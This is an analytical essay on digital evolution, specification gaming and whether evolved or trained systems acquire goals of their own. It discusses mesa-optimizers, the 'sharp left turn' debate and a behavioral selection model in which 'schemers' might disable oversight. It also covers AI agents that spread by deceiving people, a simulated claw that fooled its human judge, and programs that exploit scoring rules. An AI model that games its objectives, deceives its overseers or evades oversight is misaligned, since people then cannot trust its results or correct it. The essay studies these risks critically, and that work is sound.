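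Checking for the end of the genome only after every second copied instruction made no difference to a genome of 50 instructions. But if the genome had 51, the organism checked after 50 and after 52, so it missed the end and started copying itself again. It could stop only after 102 instructions, when it had copied the whole genome twice, which gave Avida a way of duplicating genomes that nobody had intended.

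### Mutation rates that evolve

A lineage can also protect its offspring by mutating less. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida to test whether selection would lead to a good mutation rate.

The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, to find which worked best. At each rate, they ran 50 populations for about 15,000 generations, each starting with 3,600 identical organisms of 100 instructions. Every rewarded calculation that an organism evolved to perform doubled its running speed. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per genome.

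Then they let the rate evolve, starting at either 0.001 or 10. Each offspring had a 50% chance of having a slightly different rate from its parent. The rates ended far below 4.6 from both starting points, and populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness relative to the ancestor | Equivalent number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | 10^14.45 | 48 |
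| Evolving from 10 | 10^4.61 | 15 |
| Evolving from 0.001 | 10^1.23 | 4 |

The growth formula suggests why, since between two types with the same w and v, the one with the lower U always grows faster. If U = 4.6 and 80% of mutations are harmless, only 40% of copies escape harm, so an otherwise identical type that never mutates multiplies 2.5 times as fast. That type can't improve, but this is a disadvantage only if its rival survives long enough to evolve an improvement.

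Clune and colleagues ran this contest 50 times with organisms that were identical apart from their mutation rates. Every time, the type that never mutated drove the type with the best long-term rate, 4.6, to extinction in fewer than 40 generations. In the earlier fixed-rate runs, the 4.6 rate had taken the lead only at around generation 230. Types with intermediate rates of 1.0 and 2.15 also won all their contests against the 4.6 type, though some took longer.

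The researchers suspected that the cause was rugged landscapes, where a lineage has to pass through worse genotypes to reach better ones. To test this, they built a simpler world with genomes of ten letters, each A or B. Fitness depended only on how many of each letter a genome had, and the preferred letter changed every 300 generations. When there was no valley of low fitness on the way to the better genotype, or only a narrow one, the evolved mutation rates were close to the best. Wider valleys took several mutations to cross, so the best rate rose, but the evolved rate fell.

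A low mutation rate doesn't have to win very often for this to happen. In 250 contests with a wide valley, the best rate, 0.24, beat a rate a quarter as high 149 times and lost 24 times. The other 77 contests were undecided after 300 generations. When one organism with the best rate started on the far side of the valley, so that its lineage didn't have to wait for the right mutations, the best rate won 242 times and never lost. Each time a lower rate wins, the next improvement takes longer to appear, which gives a still lower rate time to spread.

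In this study's main experiment, a mutation rate could change only by a proportion of itself, so it could become tiny but never reach zero. Lehman and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that evolution turned mutation off entirely. Living things spend time and energy on copying accurately, but the experiments included no such requirement. Clune and colleagues expect that adding one would raise evolved mutation rates, but that the rates would reach the best level only by luck.

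The study suggests that engineers working on a hard problem will often do better with a high fixed mutation rate than with one that evolves. Earlier researchers had found that evolving rates worked well on simple test problems but gave disappointing results on complex ones. Clune and colleagues think this is because the simple problems had smooth fitness landscapes.

### Rewarding novelty instead of fitness

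*Novelty search* rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates, regardless of how well it performs. Kenneth Stanley got the idea while breeding pictures on Picbreeder, a website where users choose which images reproduce. He was working from a picture that looked like an alien's face when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make.

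Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe the method in detail. The designer first decides how to describe behaviour, for example by the place where a robot finishes. The program then compares each new behaviour x with the k most similar ones, μ₁ to μ_k, in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours. Its novelty is the average distance to them:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k

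Candidates with high novelty become parents, and those above a set threshold also enter the archive. A behaviour therefore scores lower once similar ones have appeared. The program still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to end the search when one has.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze. An ordinary fitness function rewarded the robot for finishing close to the goal, which drew populations into dead ends near the goal that didn't lead to it. Novelty search rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new, so those that stopped in a dead end soon lost their reward, and others that went somewhere new became parents. Novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer trials. In a second task, it evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than robots selected for walking far.

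Novelty search also gives exact copies low scores because they repeat a known behaviour, whereas under a fitness function an exact copy of a good parent scores as well as the parent did. A lineage does well under novelty search only if it keeps producing offspring that behave in new ways, so selection should favour *evolvability*.

The same two researchers tested this in *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation* (2011). Novelty search produced more evolvable robots than fitness-based search in the maze, but not in the walking task, where a small change easily upsets a robot's balance. They then added self-adaptation, which lets genomes influence their own reproduction. Self-adaptation increased evolvability under novelty search and decreased it under fitness-based search in tasks where behaviour is this fragile.

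The Avida results don't show that genomes should never control their own mutation. The same freedom had opposite effects under the two rewards, so the reward for immediate fitness is at least partly to blame. Lehman and colleagues also claim that the problem disappears when evolution doesn't have to focus on short-term improvement, but a few robot tasks aren't enough to establish that. The studies also measured success differently. Clune and colleagues compared evolved mutation rates with the rate that gave the highest fitness, while Lehman and Stanley compared how evolvable the robots were.

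Researchers also disagree about what evolvability is. According to *Biological Evolvability*, Altenberg defined it in 1994 as "the ability of a population to produce variants fitter than any yet existing". A lineage that keeps finding new ways to fall over is not evolvable by this definition, but novelty search will reward it for a while. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) argues that the method favours lineages that move easily between behaviours, even when the range of possible behaviours is limited. The claim of inevitability seems too strong given the result for the walking robots.

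The rule about selection also applies to novelty search. Populations become diverse in whatever way the designer chose to measure. If she describes a maze robot only by where it finishes, a new route to a familiar spot isn't rewarded.

### Genes that mutation can't easily separate

Copying can also protect a trait when genes overlap, as in the Aevol populations where secretion genes that lowered their carriers' fitness shared stretches of genome with essential metabolic genes. Genes can overlap because Aevol reads them in groups of letters. Starting one letter later, or reading the opposite strand, gives different groups, so the same stretch can encode two unrelated products.

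Suppose one copy in 1,000 has a mutation that stops secretion, but 19 out of 20 of these mutations also ruin the metabolism. A healthy organism that doesn't secrete then appears only once in 20,000 copies. It has the same advantage over its neighbours as it would without the overlap and may still take over, but the average wait for it is 20 times as long.

Natural selection acted on the secretion genes all along, although Lehman and colleagues describe them as hiding from it. Secretion was a burden to every organism that did it, but selection rarely had a healthy alternative to favour.

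The finding almost went unnoticed. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, looked through the genomes by hand to see why some populations had kept secreting. He had never heard of overlapping genes and took them for an uninteresting artefact of Aevol, until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that they also occur in nature. Anecdotal evidence suggests that similar arrangements limit cheating in microbes, but nobody had studied overlapping genes in this context.

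### Tierra

For Tierra, Thomas Ray wrote one self-copying program and put it into the memory of a simulated computer that made random errors. The system had no fitness function and rewarded no tasks. To free memory, it deleted the oldest programs, and it deleted programs that caused errors sooner. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

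Many of the new programs were better at copying themselves. Some were just over a quarter of the original's length, so they had less to copy. Others copied two or three bytes on each pass through the copying loop instead of one.

The parasites had lost almost half their code, including the instructions for copying, and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. A parasite alone in memory can't reproduce, so a designer who wanted good self-copying programs would have rejected it. With hosts nearby, it can reproduce, and it has much less code to copy than they do.

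Parasites could evolve because Tierra's programs don't use numerical addresses. They mark places in their code with short patterns called templates, and a jump instruction searches nearby memory for the matching pattern, which may belong to another program. Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, show how this works with a simplified version of Ray's original program:

1. The program finds the templates at its start and end and calculates its length.
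2. It reserves that much memory for its offspring.
3. It calls its copying procedure, which has the template 1100.
4. The procedure copies the program and returns control to it.
5. The program separates from its offspring and goes back to step 2.

A mutation that flips one bit changes the procedure's template from 1100 to 1110, which also marks the program's end. The program now measures itself only as far as the procedure, so it leaves the procedure out of its offspring. The offspring is a parasite because, when it calls 1100, the search continues through memory until it finds a neighbour's procedure.

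Another flipped bit makes a host immune. After copying, the host's copy procedure jumps to the start of the host's code instead of returning control, and the host measures itself again. A parasite that calls this procedure is copied once, and then its processor runs the host's code and makes copies of the host. Ray called such hosts *hyper-parasites* because they exploit the parasites.

Programs that cooperated in copying also evolved, followed by cheaters that exploited them. None of these types has a fixed replication rate like w in the growth formula, because each type's success depends on its neighbours. Parasites can't completely replace the hosts they need, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey often do.

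Channon and Damper conclude that Tierra's ecology was more trivial than it first seemed. Two flipped bits were enough to reproduce its most impressive results, and a random search can easily find templates only four bits long. They argue that complex programs would need many more templates, and longer ones, which would make this kind of change infeasible.

This shows that parasites were close to Ray's starting program, but not that he put them there. It also shows that a set-up can greatly affect what evolves, even without a written goal. If Ray had prevented programs from running each other's code, none of these parasites could have evolved.

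Tierra eventually stopped producing surprises. Channon and Damper noted that several years had passed without reports of new phenomena, and Lehman and Stanley write that Tierra and similar systems all struggle to keep producing novelty. Tierra did not reward novelty for its own sake, and a short program that copies itself quickly can keep leaving descendants without doing anything new.

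## Whether evolved systems have an agenda of their own

Tierra had no written goal, yet many of its programs became shorter and faster at copying themselves, so evolution can seem to have had a goal of its own. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution has its own "agenda", distinct from the programmer's, when they discuss bloat, the growth of inert code in evolved programs. They explain that the programmer hopes to find the fittest program, while evolution may instead favor the programs whose fitness suffers least from reproduction.

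They put "agenda" in quotation marks, and earlier in the paper they write that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity, so they were probably describing one mechanism figuratively. But many other cases also seem to fit the phrase, and these cases suggest a broader argument.

### From selection to an agenda

The argument has four steps:

1. The effective selection criterion decides which variants persist.
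2. That criterion differs from the designer's intended goal.
3. So the population moves reliably towards outcomes that nobody chose.
4. So it makes sense to describe evolution as pursuing those outcomes.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition, if we allow for luck and the limits of mutation. Step 2 is often true, but the difference can be small, as it was for Bentley's tables.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two, because a population can keep changing without moving in any consistent direction. Suppose digital organisms of type A outcompete type B, B outcompetes C, and C outcompetes A. Whichever type is common, the type that outcompetes it can spread, so the population cycles through all three. Tierra's hosts and parasites also rose and fell in cycles.

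Evolution can push program length in a consistent direction, as in bloat, but the direction depends on how the set-up copies programs. In Aevol, the pressure for robust offspring kept genomes short, so evolution has no general tendency to make programs longer. A tendency to favour whatever copying disturbs least would account for both bloat and Aevol's short genomes, and is closer to what Lehman and colleagues wrote. Even this tendency has exceptions, since novelty search gives exact copies low scores.

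Perhaps the general goal is fitness itself. The Price equation can test this idea if we use fitness as the trait, so that w replaces z:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E(w Δw) / w̄

A variance is never negative, so the selection part cannot lower average fitness, but the second part can cancel the gain. Suppose a program keeps the best fifth of its candidates and gives each five offspring. Average fitness is 1 and the variance in fitness is 0.2 × 5² − 1² = 4, so selection adds 4. But the population stays the same size, so the next generation also averages one offspring each, and the second part must be −4. The offspring may be much better at the task than their parents were, but they now compete with one another.

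In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines several theoretical arguments that natural selection maximises fitness. According to Robert A. Wilson's review of the book, Okasha concludes that none of them justifies the claim in general, so biologists have to check it case by case. The biologist Andy Gardner disagrees, citing Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which is closely related to the variance term above. Gardner says the theorem identifies the organism's "agenda" as maximising its fitness. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), Veit recounts Okasha's retort that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. The arithmetic supports Okasha about the total change, though Gardner could reply that Fisher's theorem covers only the part due to selection.

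We also expect something that pursues a goal to find another route when one is blocked, which is relevant to step 4. Evolution often seems to do this. When Krcah stopped rewarding motionless towers, tall creatures evolved that turned somersaults. But this isn't enough to show that evolution has a goal, because a river also flows around a fallen tree without having one.

We also expect a goal-seeker to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which selection can't do. The mutation rates that evolved in Avida, for example, ended far below the best long-term rate. Some lineages did acquire harmful mutations before evolving EQU, but not because those mutations would later be useful. A programmer who thinks of evolution as pursuing an outcome will correctly expect it to keep finding loopholes, but may wrongly expect it to plan ahead.

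### Three claims in one word

"Evolved systems have an agenda" can mean at least three things:

- The process of evolution behaves as if it had a goal.
- Genes or programs have interests.
- An evolved product has goals of its own.

Daniel Dennett, whose conditions for evolution apply to computers as well as to living things, also described the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a chess player can predict that a computer will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. The prediction can be reliable whether or not the computer wants anything.

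Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one. He thinks the first is often justified, but that the second tends to over-reach and cause confusion. Veit agrees that treating natural selection as an agent is probably more harmful than useful, because it has encouraged people to see selection as directed towards a goal. He also notes that Darwin was uneasy about his own talk of nature as an agent, and that the philosopher Hannah Rubin defends such talk.

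Gardner (2019) defends agent language as a working tool. He argues that logical problems that defeat most people become easy when restated in terms of agents with goals. Biologists who think this way should therefore notice patterns they would miss if they had to track genotype frequencies.

Imagining an evolved program as a cheat seems useful for programmers, but that doesn't show that the program is one. Lehman and colleagues advise programmers to adopt an adversarial mindset and look for ways an agent could exploit their design. Someone who asks how a cheat would pass a sorting test may realize, before a run begins, that a program could return an empty list.

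The second claim, about interests, is easiest to accept when "interests" just means whatever would increase the number of copies. Biologists can treat a cactus as an agent that grows spines to survive, because spines kept animals from eating its ancestors. Okasha says this works only if the organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness.

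Some flowering plants lack that unity. Genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, stop the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, so these genes lose nothing when the pollen disappears, and they gain if the plant makes more seeds instead. Okasha argues that we can regard this male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

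Wilson doubts that we have to change agents in this way. People also have conflicting aims, and we still call them agents, so unity of purpose must be a matter of degree. One could equally say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria. His objection is a good one, but it also shows that the choice of agent matters little, because both descriptions fit the same facts about which genes get copied and neither requires a gene or a plant to want anything.

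### A bloated program and a parasite

Bloat fits the first claim fairly well. With the usual kind of mutation, populations tend to gain inert code, and a programmer who expects evolution to "seek" robustness will predict this. We can also say that inert code is in a program's interest, in the sense that more of its offspring survive intact. But the third claim doesn't apply. Inert code doesn't affect what a program does, so a bloated sorting program and a trimmed one behave identically, and neither acts to bring about its own size.

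A Tierra parasite gets itself copied by running a neighbour's copying code. Saying that it "wants a host" is a convenient summary that correctly predicts parasites will thrive where hosts are common.

The idea that a parasite wants to copy itself fails when the parasite meets an immune host and its processor ends up copying the host instead. An agent that wanted copies of itself, and knew what was happening, would avoid such hosts. The parasite runs whatever copying code it finds, as its instructions specify. Later parasites might evolve a way around the immunity, but that would be a change in the population, not a decision by the original parasite.

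### Robots that concealed food

Robots that hide food from their competitors are a harder case. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres across. Red lights marked a food source and a poison source, which a robot could tell apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also emit blue light, which the others could see.

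Each robot had a small neural network specified by 33 genes. The researchers ran 100 groups at a time, bred from the best-scoring 20% of individuals, and put the offspring into new groups at random. They continued for 500 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times.

In one version, the robots had to flash blue light at random. As they got better at finding and staying near the food, blue light became concentrated around it, and the robots evolved to be attracted to blue. This made the food crowded. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

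In another version, the robots' use of the light could evolve. The light revealed the most about the food's location at generation 16, and then the robots began to emit less light, particularly near the food. After generation 52, they were consistently less likely to light up near food than near poison.

Some robots kept lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never did, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that the more robots concealed the food, the less they gained from concealing it further. Once blue light was a poor guide to food, fewer robots followed it, so a robot that lit up attracted less competition and selection against lighting up weakened. Mutation could then keep some robots that lit up there in the population.

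Lehman and colleagues describe two other strategies from this line of research. Once robots treated blue as a sign of food, some competitors evolved to shine blue at the poison. In other experiments, some robots still lit up after finding food, but then drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them. The source for the second is a personal communication.

The robots that shone blue at the poison meet the functional definition of deception, as barnyard grass does, if their signal spread because it misled competitors. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal behaviour, concludes from such experiments that functional deception can emerge at low levels of complexity. It sensibly recommends that researchers who compare species ask how complex the deception is and in how many contexts it works, not just whether it occurs.

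The robots may not have had a goal of hiding food, since a simple rule, such as "keep the light off when the floor sensor detects food", would be enough to keep them dark. One could test for a more specific aim by putting a robot alone with the food. A robot with the simple rule would still keep its light off, whereas one that stayed dark to keep competitors away would have no reason to do so. But even if the light came on, that wouldn't prove that the robot had a goal, because a slightly longer rule that also checked for neighbours could explain it.

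The robots also evolved behaviour that their designers' criterion favoured, although its form was partly unexpected. Selection rewarded individual feeding in groups of unrelated competitors, and the researchers ran the experiment to see how this conflict of interest would affect communication.

### What a goal of its own would require

Some definitions make the third claim easy to satisfy. In AI, an "agent" can be anything that senses its surroundings and responds to them, including a thermostat. Mitri's robots are agents in this sense, but such an agent need not have a goal that it would pursue by new means in a new situation.

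To have an agenda of its own, an evolved system needs some internal way of comparing possible outcomes and choosing actions that lead to the ones it ranks higher. Selection doesn't guarantee such a mechanism, so arguing from "evolution has an agenda" to "its products have agendas" requires the further premise that evolution has produced one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) names the parts of this idea. The *base optimizer* is the training process, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to choose between systems. If the process finds a system that is itself an optimizer, that system is a *mesa-optimizer*. It chooses between its own possible outputs by a criterion called the *mesa-objective*, which may differ from the base objective.

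Suppose an evolutionary algorithm has selected two robots for leaving mazes. The first follows the left-hand wall. The second builds a map, works out where each route leads, and picks the shortest one to a lamp. During evolution there was always a lamp above the exit, so both robots got out and scored well. If someone then moves the lamp to a dead end, the first robot still follows its wall and leaves the maze. The second plans an efficient route to the dead end, and if a door closes on the way, it plans another.

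Only the second robot has a mesa-objective, which is to reach the lamp. This differs from the base objective of leaving the maze, but the difference could not show up in the scores while the lamp marked the exit. Once the lamp no longer marks the exit, the robot's skill at planning makes its mistake more persistent.

The fitness function does not specify which of these robots will evolve. Wall-following is simpler and may appear first. Mapping might evolve instead if the mazes changed often and had loops that defeat wall-followers. The number of genes also matters, since a controller with four weights, like those of Watson and colleagues, is too small to hold a map. The published accounts of Sims's creatures, Ofria's organisms and Mitri's robots give no evidence of this kind of internal search.

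### The comparison with humans

Human evolution is the usual example of a selection process that did produce planners with aims of their own. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people use contraception, and they plan and carry out years of work that won't bring them more children.

This shows that selection can produce systems with goals, and that those goals need not match the selection criterion. The first and third claims are therefore separate. Even if we say that evolution "wants" genes to spread, it doesn't follow that its products do.

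Whether we can learn anything about AI from the human case is more controversial. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that we can't. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it under control fail. People who expect it often point to how quickly human abilities grew compared with the pace of biological evolution.

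Pope attributes that speed to a peculiar feature of evolution. In most animals, he says, death wipes out what the brain has learned, but humans can pass some of it on through culture. A brain that updated itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the species' genes. If only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers don't run a training process in which each learner takes billions of steps and then disappears, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump.

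He also argues that selection shaped the genes that build a human brain, and that the brain then learned its values during a lifetime. Modern humans grew up in the modern environment, so in his terms they are a separate training run, not ancient humans who were trained in one environment and moved to another. He considers the gap between human values and genetic fitness an easily predicted result of this two-level process, and not evidence that AI systems will acquire the wrong values.

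*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one difference between two cases is not enough to rule out the whole comparison. Almost any historical comparison would fail that standard, because its mechanism would differ in some way from the case at hand. Pope also draws too sharp a line between humans and other animals, since songbirds, for example, learn songs from older birds.

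Pope's argument about rates is the stronger one. We can't infer from one species with an unusual history how often training will produce unwanted goals, or how quickly an AI will improve. But the human example still proves that unwanted goals can arise, and Pope's explanation helps identify where they might arise again. Designers of digital evolution can use selection alone or add a second level, learning within a lifetime. In Thompson's experiment, the genome specified the circuit directly. The networks that Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved could change their own connections as they ran, so selection acted on learners, as it did in human evolution. On Pope's account, a mismatch like the human one should be more likely in evolved systems that also learn.

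### One behaviour, several possible motives

Training by reward also doesn't determine what a system wants. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rewarded behaviour without making the system want reward, just as selection can favour organisms that don't want offspring. The system might end up wanting reward, wanting something that usually came before reward, or having no goal at all.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a blog post by one of the model's creators, develops this point. The model looks for the internal patterns whose actions during training do most to get those same patterns selected, and so to give them influence once the AI is in use. Several very different patterns could do well:

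- *Fitness-seekers* want that influence for its own sake, or want something close to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want it as a means to some other long-term goal, because it would give them power.
- *Kludges* pursue a collection of substitutes that happened to work in training, such as agreeing with the user or writing the expected test answers into a program.

If there is one best behaviour in training, the ideal version of each pattern produces it, so watching an AI exploit a scoring rule doesn't tell us which pattern is responsible. The patterns may act very differently later. A schemer could disable oversight when it got the chance, whereas a kludge is less likely to carry out an ambitious plan unlike anything it met in training. If any of these labels fits Ofria's organisms, it is "kludge", because responding to particular numbers was enough to pass his first test.

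Selection can't separate patterns that behave identically and get copied equally well, which limits the rule "you get what you select for". Kludges might appear first because they are simple, as exploits often do, but the model doesn't include the numbers needed to predict this.

The model's creator acknowledges larger gaps. The model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which the creator says might be the dominant cause of those motives. It also leaves out the equivalent of culture. Much human motivation comes from cultural evolution rather than from selection in the ancestral environment, and the creator expects AI motives to change during use as systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate.

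Better evidence would have to come from situations where the candidate motives predict different actions, like the maze with the lamp in a dead end. *From personas to intentions* calls for such research. It warns that training might improve an AI's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives, so the AI could pass and still behave badly in rare situations.

### Selection among competing AI systems

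Selection could also act on AI systems after training, through competition between the companies and armed forces that use them. One argument is that this will favour dangerous systems, because natural selection operates wherever competing systems vary, and selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. Organisations that hand more work to AI may outcompete those that don't. The AI agents that spread would then be the ones that gain power, deceive people and pursue their own interests. If those agents became more intelligent than humans, humans could lose control.

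The start of the argument is sound, because Dennett's three conditions can all hold. A company can copy a trained model exactly, models differ, and customers use some more than others. But the conclusion requires much more than these conditions. "Selfish" behaviour in the evolutionary sense is whatever increases a type's copies at the expense of others, and it requires no motive. To have interests and plan to advance them, an AI would need the kind of internal mechanism that the second maze robot had.

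Selfishness towards another species also brings no advantage when that species controls which individuals reproduce. Chickens are extremely numerous because people breed them for eggs and meat. An AI that customers find useful and harmless may likewise spread in place of one that harms them. But customers can select only on what they notice. Farmers who pulled up the weeds they could recognize were left with weeds that looked like rice. Similarly, a buyer who rejects every AI caught in a lie may still choose one that lies without getting caught.

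Resemblance between generations also matters. Pope notes that developers train each new AI from scratch instead of reusing the computation that went into earlier ones. A successful model may influence its successor through the developers' methods and data, but this passes on traits much less exactly than copying a genome does. Developers can also deliberately change a trait between versions, for better or worse.

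How fast a harmful type spreads depends on how often selection happens. Suppose the type makes up 10% of the systems in use and gains 10% on its rivals in every round. Its odds start at 1 to 9, so it reaches half of the total after about 23 rounds (ln 9 / ln 1.1). That leaves more than two decades to notice the trend if each round is a yearly purchase, but just over three weeks if software agents copy or replace one another every day.

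People who make this argument don't think the outcome is inevitable. They propose careful design of AI agents' motivations, constraints on what the agents can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. Muir's hens are a reason to think institutions could matter, because in his cages the harm a hen did to her neighbours counted against her family. Making companies pay for the damage their AI systems do to other people would have a similar effect, if someone could trace the damage to the system that caused it.

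## What the collections of anecdotes can and cannot show

Karl Sims's falling creatures, Ofria's organisms and many of the other cases above come from a collection of stories that researchers told about their own work. People often cite such collections as evidence of how evolution or AI behaves. Their strength as evidence depends on how the editors gathered the stories.

### How the editors gathered the stories

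Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. The preprint came out in 2018 and the journal version in 2020.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its anecdotes into four groups, only the first two of which are mainly about exploits. The first covers fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, and the second covers bugs that evolution exposed. The third contains legitimate solutions that exceeded the experimenter's expectations. The fourth contains results that resemble living things, such as simulated soft robots that evolved opposing muscles and crawled like inchworms.

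Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind published a narrower list in 2018, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. An entry has to meet the stated objective without solving the problem the designer intended, and it should clearly be a hack, not just a poor solution. Krakovna merged several earlier lists to start with 30 examples and invited readers to submit more through a form. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy, has 74 lines including headings, so it has at most about 70 entries, and the original may have grown since.

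Krakovna calls the category somewhat vague, and some entries fit it only loosely. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly tried to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. It isn't obvious what objective the chatbot met by making this mistake.

Dharna and colleagues extended the first collection to machine learning in general, with 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The editors advertised for anecdotes on social media and approached people who had told them a good story before, for instance over drinks at a conference. Their five overlapping categories are superhuman performance, flawed rewards, escapes from the intended environment, failures involving large general-purpose models, and scientific discovery.

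With one exception, the collections leave out staged tests of whether an AI will manipulate or coerce people, such as experiments that give a model an opportunity for blackmail, because they were meant to record behaviour that emerged while researchers were studying something else. Leaving out staged tests makes it less likely that the experimenter set up the result, but it also excludes the experiments in which researchers usually count how often a behaviour occurs.

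The wording of a call for anecdotes affects what people send in. Lehman and colleagues wanted to show biologists that digital evolution is creative and lifelike. The 2026 call asked for surprising behaviour "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". A higher share of alarming stories in the later collection would therefore not show that AI had become more alarming.

The three totals also cannot be added together, because the collections share contributors and some stories appear more than once. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped lead both anecdote papers, and Krakovna is an author of the second. A simulated claw that fooled its human judge by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp appears in both a DeepMind post (2020) and the 2026 collection.

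### Surprises that were correct

The robot that walked on its elbows came from a project to help damaged robots recover. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a large set of different gaits, so that a robot with a broken leg could quickly find one that still worked. The elbow gait met the condition that no foot ever touch the ground. The robot had to flip onto its back first, but the program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation, so any foot contact during the flip did not count.

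Lehman and colleagues class this gait as an unexpected but valid solution. Dharna and colleagues mention it among "exploitative behaviors" produced by different methods. Both descriptions are reasonable. The gait met the condition exactly and might help a robot with damaged feet, but it is hardly what most people mean by walking. The number of exploits in a collection therefore depends partly on what the editors think the designer wanted.

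Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism could sense whether there was food beneath it and whether it had to turn, but not whether the trail had ended. It lost points for stepping off the trail, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. But in one run, an organism got a perfect score because it had evolved to count its steps and stop at the end.

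This is an elegant solution if the organism only has to follow that trail. On a longer or shorter trail, a fixed count would stop it in the wrong place, and someone who wanted an organism that could follow any trail might call the counter an exploit.

Babak Hodjat's rule set, which seemed too small to do its job, had no such ambiguity. It had to act as a *multiplexer*, a switch that uses some of its inputs as an address to choose which other input to pass on. A multiplexer with three address inputs and eight data inputs, for example, has only 2^11 = 2,048 possible input combinations, so a complete check like the one Hodjat's group made establishes whether the rules work.

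Mario Krenn had a similar experience in physics. In 2014 he wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the optical components in his laboratory and added useful arrangements to its stock of parts. Krenn gave it two sources of photon pairs, each with three possible linked states. He assumed that the combined state could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found one with ten.

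After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn worked out why. The program had arranged the crystals so that all the photons came from either one or the other, with both possibilities present at once. The photons could then be linked in an additional way, by which crystal they came from. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know about and that physicists had never applied to this kind of problem.

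Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking software also looked too good, and in his case the simulator was at fault. Surprise shows only that a result and an expectation disagree, so someone still has to find out which is wrong.

It also helps to know how often a result happens anyway. Lehman and colleagues report that a set of evolved images won an award at a University of Wyoming student art exhibition, which gave awards to 21.3% of submissions. The award is some evidence that the images were good, but at that rate one award could easily be luck.

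### Why the stories give no rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. If the researchers also traced the cause, as Feldt did, the case shows how it happens and what might prevent it, which is useful to anyone designing a fitness function.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that the diversity and abundance of their examples suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. This is true in the sense that many researchers have a story to tell, but surprising runs could still be rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 produces a surprise worth telling. A researcher who has made 5,000 runs then has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of having seen at least one, so nearly everyone in the field could have a story.

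The number of published stories doesn't show how often runs produce exploits either. Suppose 1% of the exploits in each of two fields end up in a collection. One field has made 10,000 runs, and 32% of them produced an exploit. The other has made a million runs, and 0.32% did. Both would have 3,200 exploits and 32 published stories.

The collections could make exploits seem either more or less common than they are. They could overstate the rate because people remember and submit the strangest cases, and editors choose the best of those. Krakovna thinks her list caught on partly because it is fun to read about AI cheating. They could understate the rate because people can't submit exploits they never noticed. The KV-cache programs that discarded nothing were noticed because their score was suspiciously close to perfect. A program that exploited the same fault less completely might have passed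 for a good one.

Published papers don't supply the missing information. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, and leave out surprising results because surprise seems too subjective for a paper or because the results had nothing to do with the research question.

Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, perhaps with physiological measurements to check the answers. This would be an improvement, but it would measure surprise rather than exploits, and an expert who expects her first fitness function to fail won't be surprised when it does. To measure exploits, researchers could list a set of runs in advance, write down what would count as success, and have someone else inspect every winner, including the unremarkable ones.

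### Memory, retelling and the tank story

Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight and argue that the experimenters themselves are well placed to report how surprised they were. But the experimenters also know the outcome, and some were recalling events from two decades earlier. Hindsight may have made them understate their surprise, while years of telling the story at conferences may have made them exaggerate it. A prediction written down before the run would show whether the result differed from what they expected, but few people keep one.

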